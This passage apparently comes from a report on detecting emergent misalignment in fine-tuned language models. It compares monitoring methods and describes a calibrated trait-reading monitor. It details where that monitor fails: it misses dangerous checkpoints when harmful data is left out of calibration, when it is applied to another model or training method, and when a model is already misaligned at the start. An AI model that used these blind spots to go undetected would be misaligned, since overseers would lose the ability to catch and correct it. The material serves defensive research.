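| Accuracy | Any model that answers questions | Normal conversations without a decline | A correct answer for every turn | Mostly the cost of the labels |
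| Attribution to the instruction | Usually the model's weights | Normal conversations of equal length | None | From almost nothing for attention to many reruns |

Trait readings take little work, but only after a large calibration. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated each model on 12 fine-tuning runs with 13 checkpoints each, and each checkpoint answered 72 questions, for a total of 11,232 answers per model. GPT-4o judged each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. Checking a later run directly with the same questions would take 936 answers, so an operator would have to monitor 12 more runs before the answers saved equalled those used in calibration. Since the readings did not consistently change before behaviour did, a company that fine-tunes only a few times would do better to ask the questions directly.

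The calibration also has to include harmful examples. When Nghiem and colleagues left out both the harmful-advice data and the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can fail on a different model or training method. Applied without recalibration to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, although it caught all of them in Phi-4, another model of that size. When the researchers updated all the parameters instead of a small added set, the monitor missed 22%. It never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, because their starting state was the baseline.

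A company that rents its model through another company's service usually can't read the model's activations. It can still ask the model Kaplan's test questions after each update, and should do so with reasoning both on and off if the supplier allows it.
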